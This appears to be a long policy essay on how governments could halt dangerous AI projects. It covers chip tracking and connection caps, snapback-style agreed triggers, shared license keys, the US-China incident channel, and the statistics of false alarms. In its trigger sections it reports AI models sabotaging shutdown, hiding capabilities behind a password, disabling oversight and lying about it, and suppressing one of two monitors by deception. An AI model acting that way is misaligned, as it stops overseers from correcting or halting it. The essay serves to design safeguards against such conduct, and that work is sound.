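The chip industry's first objection is that the technology isn't ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the act, says Nvidia's own staff told him in technical discussions that "of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the staff never put this in writing and that Nvidia didn't respond to a request to confirm it.

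Foster has a stake in the matter, but Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence abroad makes his account easy to believe. The two sides may also mean different things by "feasible." It is clearly possible to locate chips when the customer cooperates, but locating them when the owner wants to cheat, as a law aimed at smugglers would require, is much less proven.

The security objection is that these controls add code and data that attackers could exploit. Every chip that responds to a server runs software that could contain a flaw, and some owners keep their machines off the internet to protect them. A database of where the world's AI chips are and who uses them would be an attractive target for spies and saboteurs. Some countries also restrict what data may leave their territory.

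Supporters can point to several answers in the 2026 amendment. When Commerce considers stronger mechanisms, it would have to give priority to confidentiality and cybersecurity, and it couldn't read the section as an order to meaningfully weaken a chip's security. It would also have to explain how the rule works in countries with data laws. Commerce might let owners of isolated sites use inspections instead of timed replies. Nvidia's argument against kill switches is weak when applied to a chip that only replies to location checks, because a hacker who took over the server could falsify locations but couldn't stop the chip. The database is a harder problem. Splitting it among several custodians would limit how much a thief could take, but would also slow down an official who needed an address at night.

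The cost is difficult to judge before Commerce chooses a method. Timed replies need some servers and very little data, while inspections need staff. At an assumed $10,000 a visit, inspecting 500 overseas sites twice a year would cost $10 million. That is small for an industry this size, but inspection costs would weigh on a small cloud company with a few hundred chips. Huizenga's 2025 draft offers buyers a possible benefit in return, suggesting that verified chips could lead to looser export rules and larger shipments to partner countries.

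Huang argues more broadly that keeping Nvidia out of China gives its Chinese rival Huawei a protected home market. The Business Times calls this the strongest argument against the new restrictions. It is a good argument against banning sales, but a much weaker one against tracking, because tracking could make governments more willing to allow sales. The amendment still lets the secretary waive the requirements if, among other conditions, they place an undue burden on American competitiveness. He must send Congress detailed figures 30 days before he does so.

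Nvidia earns more if it can sell to more countries with fewer checks, and The Korea Times reports that it lobbied hard against curbs on Chinese companies that use its chips in data centers outside China. It now says it supports legislation to authorize such curbs, a change that came just before Huang had to testify. Running its own tracking program also gives Nvidia some influence over what the law might require. The other side would also benefit financially from limits. American AI developers would have more chips to buy and weaker competitors if fewer chips went abroad, and companies that sell verification services would gain customers if the law required verification.

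### Limits on linking chips

A manufacturer could instead build chips that work together at full speed only in small groups. This would hinder the training of large models, which takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. In one version, which researchers at RAND have called a "fixed set," each chip has fast connections only to a predetermined group of others.

Such a cap would greatly slow training. If a chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a cluster of 25,000 chips needs about 46 days to complete 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. A group of 256 would need more than 12 years. The limit applies from the day the chip leaves the factory, so no one has to detect a danger, make a decision or send an order.

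The owner would try to join many groups over slower connections. If each chip may send one gigabit a second outside its group of 256, the group needs about a minute to send two terabytes of model updates. A group that computes for 10 seconds between exchanges would then spend about 86 percent of its time waiting, but one that computes for 1,000 seconds would wait only 6 percent of the time. Researchers have trained models with infrequent exchanges, though the models usually learn somewhat less well. The cap would therefore have to cover total outside traffic as well as group size, and better training methods would weaken it every year.

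The closest real-world test of limiting chip connections had a discouraging result. In 2022, American export rules restricted chips partly by the speed of their connections to other chips, so Nvidia sold China the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links. The Chinese developer DeepSeek later reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in about two months, using software designed around the slow links. The Commerce Department had already dropped the connection-speed test and restricted the H800 in October 2023. The H800 rules slowed connections without capping the number of connected chips, so strictly limiting chips to a fixed set might have worked better. Still, DeepSeek's result shows how quickly engineers adapt to a limit they know in advance.

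A cap also doesn't prevent a trained model from running. A group of 256 chips has ample memory to run a very large one, so an escaped system could run within a single group.

The cap would always be in force, so a drug company or weather service that needs 5,000 chips for one problem would face the same limit as a secret AI project. The cap would also complicate repairs. If one chip in a hundred failed each month, a group of 256 would lose about 29 in a year, and a spare from outside the group wouldn't connect at full speed. The manufacturer could ship each group with spares or sign a new membership list after a repair.

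According to the 2025 survey of hardware mechanisms by O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, chips could report how their cluster is configured, along with their location and the amount of compute used. Reporting a cluster's size would burden honest buyers less than capping it. Officials would learn that somebody had connected 25,000 chips while the training run still had weeks to go, but they would then need a way to stop the run. The survey leaves many of the technical questions open and calls for more research before anyone relies on such mechanisms.

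Governments could also let companies sell capped chips freely and require a license for uncapped ones. The drug company would apply for uncapped chips, and an official would again have to decide whether to trust it. If the manufacturer could raise a chip's cap later with a signed file, the drug company wouldn't have to buy new hardware, but anyone who stole the signing key could raise the cap for everyone.

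## Agreeing on triggers between governments in advance

An AI project's supplies often cross several borders. Suppose a project rents 20,000 chips in Malaysia. An American company designed them, a Taiwanese company made them on Dutch lithography machines, and a Korean company supplied the memory. The US government could stop new deliveries with a letter like the one it sent Anthropic, and the Dutch government could stop the servicing of the lithography machines, which is needed to make later chips. But only Malaysia could get someone into the building that week, unless an American company runs the data center. The host country can act fastest, but it may lose jobs and tax revenue if it does.

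Several governments can also take longer to act than one. In June, the US government took up to 41 hours to decide and find a legal basis. If five governments each took 41 hours, one after another, the project would gain about eight and a half days.

Governments could agree in advance on which facts would trigger a cutoff, such as a training run above a stated size without a permit, and on who certifies them. They could list what each state then does and by what hour, so that the Netherlands stops servicing while the host country disconnects the site. They could also agree on how the cutoff ends, which Commerce left open in June.

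Governments don't currently coordinate export controls through triggers agreed in advance. The 42 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which keeps shared lists of sensitive goods, decide by consensus, so any member, including Russia, can block a new entry.

### How the Iran snapback reversed the veto

The best-known trigger that a deadlock can't block is the "snapback" of United Nations sanctions on Iran. In July 2015, Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States to limit its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions. The UN Security Council endorsed the deal on July 20 in Resolution 2231. The sanctions relief began in January 2016, but the resolution included a procedure for bringing the old sanctions back:

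1. Any country in the deal could notify the Council of what it believed was "significant non-performance."
2. If no member proposed a resolution to continue the relief within 10 days, the Council's president had to propose one.
3. The Council had to vote within 30 days of the notification.
4. Unless the Council adopted the resolution, six earlier sanctions resolutions applied again from midnight GMT after the thirtieth day.

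A Security Council resolution needs nine of the 15 votes and no veto from the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). Russia or China could normally veto new sanctions on Iran. Here the Council was voting on whether to continue sanctions relief, so a veto could only bring the sanctions back.

The deal also had a dispute procedure that could take 35 days on top of the 30-day period, so a country that followed every step might wait 65 days. That is about half of a four-month doubling time.

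### What happened when states used it

The first attempt to restore the sanctions failed. The United States had left the deal in May 2018, but on August 20, 2020 it notified the Council, arguing that the resolution still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the 15 members objected, and the Council's president declined to act. When the United States declared the sanctions back in force on September 19, almost every other government ignored it. The resolution set a precise timetable but left room for dispute over which countries could start the process.

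France, Germany and the United Kingdom made the second attempt on August 28, 2025. By then Iran had more than 40 times as much enriched uranium as the deal allowed. The three countries offered to delay the sanctions for up to six months if Iran resumed talks, let inspectors back in and accounted for its most highly enriched uranium. They judged that Iran hadn't met these conditions.

On September 19 the Council voted on continuing the relief. Four members voted in favor, nine voted against and two abstained, so the resolution failed without a veto. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension failed by the same count on September 26. The sanctions returned at 00:00 GMT on September 28.

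The clock ran as planned, but the three countries did not successfully start it until more than six years after Iran first exceeded the deal's limits in July 2019. They probably acted when they did because their right to use the mechanism was due to expire on October 18, 2025. A mechanism like this can prevent a veto, but governments can still delay starting it.

Russia, China and Iran called the snapback invalid. They argued that France, Germany and the UK had broken their own commitments, for instance by keeping sanctions they should have lifted in 2023, and had never completed the dispute procedure. The European countries replied that they had started that procedure in January 2020 and that Iran's violations were clear. On October 18, Russia, China and Iran wrote to the UN that Resolution 2231 had expired.

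Governments split the same way over compliance. The European Union restored its sanctions on September 29, 2025, and the United Kingdom and Japan acted within days. Turkey, which has close trade ties with Iran, froze the assets of listed people and companies on October 1. Russia and China refused to recognize the sanctions and resisted reviving the UN committee and expert panel that would monitor them. In late October, CNN reported, citing European intelligence sources, that ships had carried about 2,000 tons of a chemical used to make missile propellant from China to Iran since September 29.

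So the snapback could overcome a veto in the Council but couldn't force the outvoted countries to comply. A project would struggle to replace its AI chips if the Netherlands, Taiwan and the United States all complied, though Chinese chipmakers might fill some of the gap if China refused.

A snapback also requires earlier restrictions to restore, and the UN has never imposed any on AI. A group of chip-exporting countries could create such restrictions by adopting a supply ban now and immediately suspending it. If any member complained, the suspension would end unless a majority voted to continue it.

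The drafters of an AI agreement should change two details of the Iranian model. Resolution 2231 protected lawful contracts signed before the sanctions returned, and a similar clause would let a project with a large order keep receiving chips for months. Restored sanctions are also too hard to lift. Lifting them takes a new resolution, which any permanent member can veto, so a mistaken snapback could last indefinitely. An AI agreement could require a new vote every 90 days to keep the cutoff in place.

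### What the AI proposals would trigger

Under the three main proposals for AI, governments would judge a project largely by the compute it uses in training, because they can count operations before anyone knows what the model can do.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes the plan closest to an automatic trigger, which it calls a "pause button." A treaty body or group of governments would set a limit on training compute, and the paper mentions 10²⁵ operations as a possible initial limit. Chips would keep a running total and halt when a run was about to exceed the limit. An expert panel would lower the limit as developers learned to train equally capable models with less compute.

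The 25,000-chip cluster that would need about 46 days to perform 10²⁶ operations would reach 10²⁵ in less than five. A committee that met after learning of the run would often be too late, which is a good reason to put the limit in the hardware. But the secure modules that the paper relies on don't exist yet and need years of research. A developer could also split one run into several smaller ones, as the paper concedes. Until the modules exist, the plan depends on people deciding to refuse chip licenses.

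In *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory suggested in late 2024 that countries agree to halt potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came "too close to loss of control." Public AI safety institutes would judge when that point had been reached. Developers could continue with general-purpose systems if they showed a regulator that the yearly risk of losing control was below a level such as 0.002 percent. No one currently knows how to measure a risk that small for an AI model, so regulators might approve everything or nothing, depending on how strict they were.

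*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty under which a developer that crossed a compute threshold would have to submit to audits. If AI safety institutes found an unacceptable risk, the countries in the treaty would have to make sure that development paused. Crossing the threshold would therefore trigger only the audits, and a pause would need two further decisions, one by the institutes and one by the government concerned.

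Scholefield and colleagues would let the institutes set the threshold. The earlier plans they reviewed would start regulating at anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. They also report that an institute may only be able to run the most sensitive tests on models developed in its own country. Other governments would then have to accept its findings. Beijing would find it hard to trust an American institute's findings about an American model, and Washington would have the same difficulty with a Chinese institute's findings about a Chinese model.

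One plan in their review, proposed by Robert Trager and colleagues, is closer to a supply cutoff. An international organization would certify that countries enforce common AI standards, and certified countries would restrict their AI trade with uncertified ones. A country that lost its certificate would lose some of its supplies without a separate vote on sanctions.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed text. It is a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about AI far more capable than people. Under the draft, countries would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and either side could refuse. The 25,000-chip cluster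 would reach the upper limit in about 11 hours, so requiring approval first is much safer than ordering a halt later.

The draft is weaker once a training run has started. A technical body could order a pause if it saw worrying capabilities, but the United States and China could each veto its decisions. Read literally, the draft lets either government veto a pause on its own company's run. Requiring both sets of inspectors to approve each further stage of training would fix this, because the run would then stop if they disagreed.

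The body's director could also tighten the limits immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after 30 days unless a council approved it. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, and either could block approval. Unlike in the Iranian snapback, a deadlock would therefore end the restrictions. This protects both governments from an overzealous director, but a country that wanted to resume training could wait 30 days and then block approval.

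| Arrangement | Trigger | Who judges | Automatic? | Result of a deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran snapback | A complaint by one country in the deal | The complaining country; the Council can only vote to keep the relief | Yes, 30 days after the complaint | Sanctions return |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | A limit on training compute | A treaty body sets the limit and the chip counts | Yes, with hardware that nobody has built | Chips stop if nobody renews their licenses |
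| Scholefield and colleagues | A finding of unacceptable risk | Public AI safety institutes | No, governments must order the pause | Training continues |
| Scher and colleagues, new runs | A planned run above 10²² operations | American and Chinese inspectors | Yes, a run can't start without both approvals | The run doesn't start |
| Scher and colleagues, runs under way | Worrying capabilities or behavior | The technical body, subject to either veto | No | The run continues |

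### Sharing the keys to chip licenses

Governments could control chips jointly by sharing the signing key for chip licenses. Any k of the n governments could sign a license together, as the custodians of a single regulator's key would. Their key shares would produce one ordinary signature, so the chips would not need to be redesigned.

The key could work under either of two rules. Under a renewal rule, chips keep working only if k governments sign new licenses. Under a stopping rule, licenses renew automatically unless k governments sign an order to stop. With five governments and k set at three, the two rules give the same result whenever all five take a side, because one side must have at least three votes. They can differ when a government abstains, can't decide or fails to act.

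| Want to continue | Want to stop | Don't act | Three must sign to renew | Three must sign to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0 | Chips keep working | Chips keep working |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | Chips stop | Chips stop |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | Chips stop | Chips keep working |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | Chips stop | Chips keep working |

Under the renewal rule, deadlock therefore favors the governments that want to stop chip supplies, while under the stopping rule it favors those that want to continue them. The drawback of the renewal rule is that supplies can stop even when nobody wants them to, as the last row shows.

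Stricter renewal rules reduce the number of governments needed to stop the chips. Any two can do it by refusing to sign if four of five signatures are required, and any one can if all five are. Stricter rules also make accidental stops more likely. Suppose each government independently has a 5 percent chance of missing a monthly signature. Over a year, the chance of at least one accidental stop is about 1.4 percent if three of five must sign, 24 percent if four must and 95 percent if all five must. A reserve of unexpired licenses would cover short lapses.

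The renewal rule is also harder to defy, because nobody can produce a valid license if too few governments sign. Under the stopping rule, a server can already issue licenses, and the cutoff works only if its operator obeys the order to stop. A government that physically controlled the server could ignore the other four.

Choosing the five countries would be the hardest part. If the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and China each held a share, Washington and two allies could renew licenses over China's objection, so China would probably refuse to join. If every renewal needed both an American and a Chinese signature, either country could shut down all the licensed chips in the other, including those serving hospitals, by refusing to sign, and I expect neither would accept that.

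A narrower version seems more plausible, in which each country would license its own chips for ordinary use and only permission to join a very large cluster would need both countries' signatures. This is MIRI's two-inspector rule in cryptographic form. The pause-button paper describes a related idea for finished models. Chips would encrypt a model's weights during training, and several parties would have to agree before anyone could run the model elsewhere. That would hinder theft and early release, but the developer could still use the model internally.

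### The US–China incident channel

The closest the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have come to discussing a trigger is a promise to tell each other about accidents. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a channel for AI incidents at their summit in late September 2026, according to *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026). The White House told reporters that they also set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue," which would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

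Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more detail on the US-China alert channel in New York on November 10. Each side would promptly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own superintelligence models, according to *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026), an article by the Azerbaijani news agency Report based on the official text. The governments would also share methods for testing new models before release. Bessent warned that the two countries' interests wouldn't always coincide. Two days later, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) still called the channel "proposed."

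The word "superintelligence" could leave it unclear which incidents the US and China have agreed to report to each other. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that the two presidents agreed to use the word for AI generally, which would probably make the break-in at Hugging Face reportable. But no existing model is superintelligent in the usual sense, so either government could rely on that meaning to stay silent without breaking the agreement. A list of reportable incidents would prevent this.

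The US and Chinese governments might not hear about an incident in time to report it. Lee and Hedlin point out in their October 2026 commentary, *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government. The White House accord that leading AI companies signed in September doesn't require it either, and sets no deadlines. China's regulators have broader powers, but several agencies share the work and none specializes in AI safety. Lee and Hedlin expect binding, verifiable agreements to take a long time.

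It seems right that domestic reporting has to come first. If OpenAI had told Washington about its agents' July break-in only once it realized they were responsible, even a perfect hotline wouldn't have got the news to Beijing until nine days after the intrusion began. The hotline also doesn't oblige anyone to stop anything. In a cutoff, governments would mainly use it to warn each other that a project in the other's territory was out of control, or to explain that a sudden shutdown at home wasn't preparation for an attack.

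Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions made using AI, but no written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump also said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

By early December 2026, no state appeared to have made a binding commitment to cut off an AI project if a set condition was met. The European Union's AI Act comes closest. Its threshold of 10²⁵ operations binds 27 countries, but crossing it brings duties such as testing and incident reporting rather than a cutoff. The European Commission can separately require a company to withdraw a model, but only by making a new decision.

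### Sovereignty, cheating and rivalry

Governments are reluctant to let foreigners decide when a domestic industry stops. Supporters of agreed triggers can reply that each state would carry out the cutoff itself, as under the conditional treaty. That reduces the loss of control, but it also lets a government refuse when a cutoff is most needed.

An agreement among supplier countries avoids much of the sovereignty problem because they could commit to a common trigger without the signature of the country being cut off. The Netherlands can stop servicing chipmaking machines, and the United States can stop selling chips, without that country's permission. Sovereignty is a much bigger obstacle when the target is one of the suppliers.

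Taiwan is a special case because it makes most of the world's advanced AI chips but most governments don't recognize it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for its nuclear program. Taiwan isn't in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Governments may also promise to stop and then continue in secret. MIRI proposes making large clusters hard to hide. Within 120 days, countries would move every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared sites and register them. Intelligence agencies, interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers would help find any left undeclared. A country would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours. Until then, others could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. An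 operator could delete a training run in that time but would struggle to remove thousands of chips unseen.

The veto is again the weak point, because each challenge inspection would need the council's consensus and China or the United States could block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes against it within 12 hours. But no state is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997, perhaps because openly accusing another government is politically risky even when the procedure is easy.

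A country can also withdraw from an agreement. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and that treaty requires only three months' notice. Notice of withdrawal should therefore be a trigger in an AI agreement, so that supplies stop before the country's obligations end.

The most serious objection is rivalry, since each government may suspect that the other wants a trigger because it is behind. Scher and colleagues concede that their plan would give up the American lead. They argue that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, so a halt has to bind both countries to be worth much. They also argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify giving up the lead.

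The first reply is a good one for a government that already wants to stop. The second persuades only governments that accept the estimate, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt. A leader who thought the risk was one in a thousand, and feared that the other side had a hidden data center, might reasonably refuse.

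Rivals have agreed on limits before, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in their nuclear treaties, but each of them could count the other's missile silos from space. A satellite can find a data center, but it can't show whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Governments will therefore find it easier to agree on triggers they can check from outside, such as unregistered chips or a refused inspection, than on triggers that depend on what a model can do.

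## Setting triggers and limiting false alarms

A trigger that outsiders can check easily, such as an unregistered chip, may be weak evidence that a project is dangerous. A model's behavior is stronger evidence, but it usually comes later. Whoever writes a trigger has to weigh early, easy checks against stronger evidence, and the bills before Congress leave much of that tradeoff unsettled. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, calls it "dangerously unclear" when a shutdown would be justified.

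### Five possible triggers

Harm is the most convincing trigger, but it comes last. Under the AI Kill Switch Act's threshold of 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, for example, investigators could easily count the deaths but might need weeks to show that the system caused them. A developer who wants to avoid a halt can dispute the cause or present one attack as several smaller ones.

Harm spread thinly over many victims may never reach such a limit. For *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) had two language models from rival companies classify about 1,400 reported cases of AI harm. In about 80 percent of the 1,213 cases he kept, nothing stopped the system. Better triggers would not have helped in every one of these, because in many deepfake and fraud cases nobody had clear authority to act.

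Resistance to shutdown can appear before a system does serious damage, but only if somebody tries to stop it by then. Perez cites an experiment with more than 100,000 trials on 13 models, in which some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in up to 97 percent of runs to finish a task. In a separate benchmark of realistic, harmless situations, the rate of misbehavior linked to shutdown was about 16 percent. A trigger tied to contrived tests would therefore fire for models that rarely resist in ordinary use.

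In ordinary use, a developer can avoid a trigger based on resistance to shutdown by never trying to stop the system. Regulators could require a routine weekly stop, but a crashed program can look like one that is resisting. Resistance during the weekly stop might also fall under the AI Kill Switch Act's exclusion for structured testing.

A trigger based on measured capability can fire before a model has harmed anyone. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes "tripwire capabilities," detected by special tests, that would halt development until the developers had effective safeguards. But the developer often runs the tests, and a model may do badly on purpose. In one demonstration that Perez describes, researchers trained a model to hide a capability unless the user supplied a secret password. Developers could also aim for scores just below the limit. Adam Thierer of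 the R Street Institute told Reason he worries that such rules create "a sort of false baseline of safety," because companies meet the requirement and then stop improving.

A capable model is also not necessarily dangerous, since one that can write cyberattacks may have good safeguards. Compute is an even weaker sign of danger. Officials can measure it from power use and cloud bills before training finishes, but most large training runs are harmless. Developers could evade a compute limit by splitting a run, and an escaped model would not trigger it.

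A missing report is the easiest trigger to measure, because the report either arrived by the deadline or didn't. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, suggested an extreme version to Hall, in which every data center chip would stop unless it received a message from the authorities each minute. Similarly, the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, which Perez quotes, required a driver who ran over a small warning explosive to stop and to treat the absence of any further signal as a sign of danger.

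Late reports have many innocent causes, so a trigger based on them would produce frequent false alarms. Similarly, an outage of the license servers could stop lawful chips. An attacker could cause a false alarm by blocking a rival's reports. Railways already face deliberate false alarms. According to Perez, one British train operator recorded 219 malicious uses of passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay. The trigger would also miss a dishonest operator who sends a false report on time.

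The AI company Magic has adopted a version that is harder to fake. Its policy is to halt development if its models pass certain benchmark scores before it has adequate tests for dangerous capabilities, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The halt doesn't require proof that a model is dangerous, and the company can avoid it by having the tests ready in time. The evaluation still faults Magic for setting no explicit threshold for a pause once the tests find a danger.

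| Trigger | When it fires | Ease of measurement | How someone could game it | Sensible first response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm done | Last | Easy to count, slow to attribute | Dispute the cause, divide one incident into several | Halt the system |
| Resistance to shutdown | When someone first tries to stop the system | Fair, but crashes look similar | Never try to stop it; the system hides its resistance | Cut network access and halt briefly |
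| Measured capability | Before release, if the tests are ready | Slow and uncertain | Train to just below the limit; the model underperforms | Hold the release and test further |
| Compute use | During or before training | Easy for declared sites | Split the run, use hidden chips | Inspect |
| Missing report | At a fixed deadline | Very easy | Send a false report, or block an honest one | Call the operator, then inspect |

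The response to a trigger, shown in the last column, matters as much as the choice of trigger. Triggers based on compute or missing reports go off early and often, so they should usually lead to an inspection. A halt should require something closer to evidence of danger.

### How often an alarm would be real

Even an accurate trigger will mostly produce false alarms if real emergencies are rare. The numbers here are invented for illustration, because nobody knows the true ones. Suppose that in any year there is a 1 percent chance of a real emergency, that the trigger detects 90 percent of real emergencies, and that it has a 5 percent chance of firing in a year without one. Then:

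real alarms = 1% × 90% = 0.90% a year

false alarms = 99% × 5% = 4.95% a year

chance that an alarm is real = 0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 4.95) ≈ 15%

Officials who halted a project at every alarm would be wrong more than five times out of six. Suppose instead that they require two signals, each with the same error rates, and that the signals are independent, so a mistake by one does not make a mistake by the other more likely. Both fire in 81 percent of real emergencies (90% × 90%) and in 0.25 percent of ordinary years (5% × 5%), so an alarm is real about 77 percent of the time. But officials miss 19 percent of emergencies instead of 10 percent.

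The benefit of requiring two alarms depends mostly on the monitors being independent. Two monitors that read the same computer logs, or send their alerts over the same network, can fail together. If a fifth of each monitor's false alarms come from a cause that sets off both, the chance that a double alarm is real falls to about 41 percent.

When both signals must fire, an AI system could prevent a halt by using deception to suppress just one of them. If it did this in half of all real emergencies, detection would fall from 81 percent to about 40 percent.

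| Rule | Real emergencies detected | False alarms in an ordinary year | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 90% | 5% | 15% |
| Either of two signals | 99% | 9.75% | 9% |
| Both signals, independent | 81% | 0.25% | 77% |
| Both signals, a fifth of false alarms shared | 81% | 1.2% | 41% |
| Both signals, one suppressed in half of emergencies | 40% | 0.25% | 62% |

Such deception is a realistic worry. Perez reports experiments in which models disabled their oversight mechanisms and denied it when asked. He also describes Triton, malware that attackers planted in a Saudi petrochemical plant to reprogram the controllers meant to shut it down safely. Investigators found the malware in 2017 only because it accidentally shut the plant down. Designers should therefore pair signals that fail for different reasons, and make sure no single intruder can reach both. One such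 pair is an electricity meter read by hand and a report from an employee.

False alarms also become more likely as officials monitor more projects. With 20 projects and one signal each, the chance of at least one false alarm a year would be 64 percent. Requiring two independent signals would cut it to about 5 percent. Officials can also make alarms more reliable by watching suspicious projects more closely. If a project has a 10 percent yearly chance of an emergency rather than 1 percent, an alarm from a single signal is real two times out of three.

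All these figures assume that people act on the alarm. In November 2014, alarms sounded in the control room of DuPont's chemical plant in La Porte, Texas. The staff blamed the high pressure on a familiar equipment fault, according to Perez, and the toxic release killed four workers. OpenAI's staff made a similar mistake when they let an evaluation continue after the June 27 alert. If people act on only half of the alarms, a trigger that detects 90 percent of emergencies stops only 45 percent of them. Frequent false alarms make people even less likely to act, because they come to expect a harmless explanation.

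### How sure officials need to be

A 15 percent chance of danger might be plenty of reason to stop a project or far too little, depending on what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability that the danger is real. Let C be the cost of a needless halt, and H the harm that a justified halt averts, after subtracting what that halt itself costs. Then:

expected loss from halting = (1 − p) × C

expected loss from carrying on = p × H

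Halting is better when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to:

p > C ÷ (C + H)

Suppose a justified halt would avert $10 billion of harm. If a needless halt costs $1 billion, officials should act when the probability of danger exceeds 9 percent, so an alarm from a single signal is enough. If it costs $5 billion, the threshold is 33 percent and they should wait for both signals. If it costs $50 billion, the threshold is 83 percent and even alarms from both signals don't justify a halt.

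The same reasoning helps to choose between the one-signal and two-signal rules in advance. The rules differ only when the main signal fires and the other does not. With the invented numbers, about 2 percent of those alarms are real, so the one-signal rule is better only if H is more than about 52 times C. A designer who believes that AI could cause a catastrophe on that scale should accept many more false alarms than one who is worried about ordinary cyberattacks.

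The formula gives little guidance when H is enormous. If a halt costing $10 billion might avert $10 trillion of harm, officials should act at a probability of 0.1 percent. They could hardly ever rule out a probability that low, so they would be halting projects almost continuously. Those figures are a better argument for not starting the project than for giving it a sensitive trigger. H is also smaller if the halt comes late, because some of the harm has already happened.

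### What makes a needless halt cheap or expensive

A halt costs less if officials can reverse it quickly. At the rent assumed earlier, a 50,000-chip site earns $3 million a day. An 18-day halt, the length of the June order against the two Claude models, would cost $54 million in lost rent, and a two-day halt $6 million. If a justified halt averts $100 million of harm, an alarm needs a 35 percent chance of being real to justify the long halt and about a 6 percent chance to justify the short one. An alarm with a 15 percent chance would therefore justify only the short halt. But if inspectors can't learn anything in two days, the short halt merely postpones the harm.

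A short halt does little harm to a training run, because developers save copies of their progress and can resume from the latest one. Halting a model that other people rely on is much more expensive. If the same site also served customers who would lose $50 million a day, a two-day halt would cost $106 million, and the threshold would rise from 6 percent to 51 percent.

That dependence is growing and often hard to see. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, a cybersecurity executive warns that workflows built on a model could stop overnight if it suddenly disappears. He adds that a shutdown could cause economic harm if it is "triggered too aggressively or without clear standards." Another executive in the article expects smaller companies to suffer most, since they are more likely to depend on one model and have less money for alternatives. Both men sell security products, but neither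 point is an argument for buying them.

A cutoff that affects hospitals, payment systems or water supply may cause deaths. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, warns that a widespread emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure could affect billions of people by interrupting medical care, food and water. The harm rises abruptly as an outage continues. A hospital might manage on paper records and backup software for a day but not for two weeks.

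Sudden shutdowns can also be dangerous in themselves. Perez points out that a chemical plant can't switch off abruptly, because the running process keeps heat and pressure under control. If an AI system helps run such a plant, the plant's operators need time to take over before the system loses its compute. Some agents will also leave behind scheduled tasks and instructions that other systems continue to follow.

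The damage from a halt can continue after the halt ends. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government imposed a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico. Drilling rigs left the Gulf and two drilling companies later went bankrupt, according to Perez, who cites an estimate of roughly 60,000 lost jobs. That estimate probably can't separate the effects of the moratorium from those of the spill, since they happened together. But an AI company that lost its customers during a mistaken halt might not get them back after officials admitted the error.

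The AI Kill Switch Act, a draft bill from the U.S. House of Representatives, would require the Department of Homeland Security to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes rules about the shutdown equipment that developers keep ready. The secretary would have no explicit duty to consider that risk when giving an emergency order, which need only be proportionate to the incident. A one-sentence amendment could add that duty.

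If hospitals and other users have a second supplier and know how to switch to it, officials can halt a model on weaker evidence. Gruetzemacher argues that decision-makers will also be more willing to order a shutdown if they know that the harm will be manageable. A government could therefore make its triggers more sensitive by paying for backups, even without better ways to detect problems.

### Stock market circuit breakers

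Gruetzemacher uses existing automatic halts in other fields as a model. He would apply automatic circuit breakers to accidents in which AI systems interact too fast for people to follow. He prefers step-by-step escalation that officials authorize when a system is deliberately resisting. He considers automatic triggers generally unsuitable for the broadest infrastructure shutdowns because a false alarm would be so destructive.

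The best-known automatic trigger is in the US stock market. Under the rules in force in March 2020, all trading stopped for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index fell 7 percent below the previous day's close, and for another 15 minutes if it fell 13 percent. These halts applied only before 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20 percent would have ended trading for the day.

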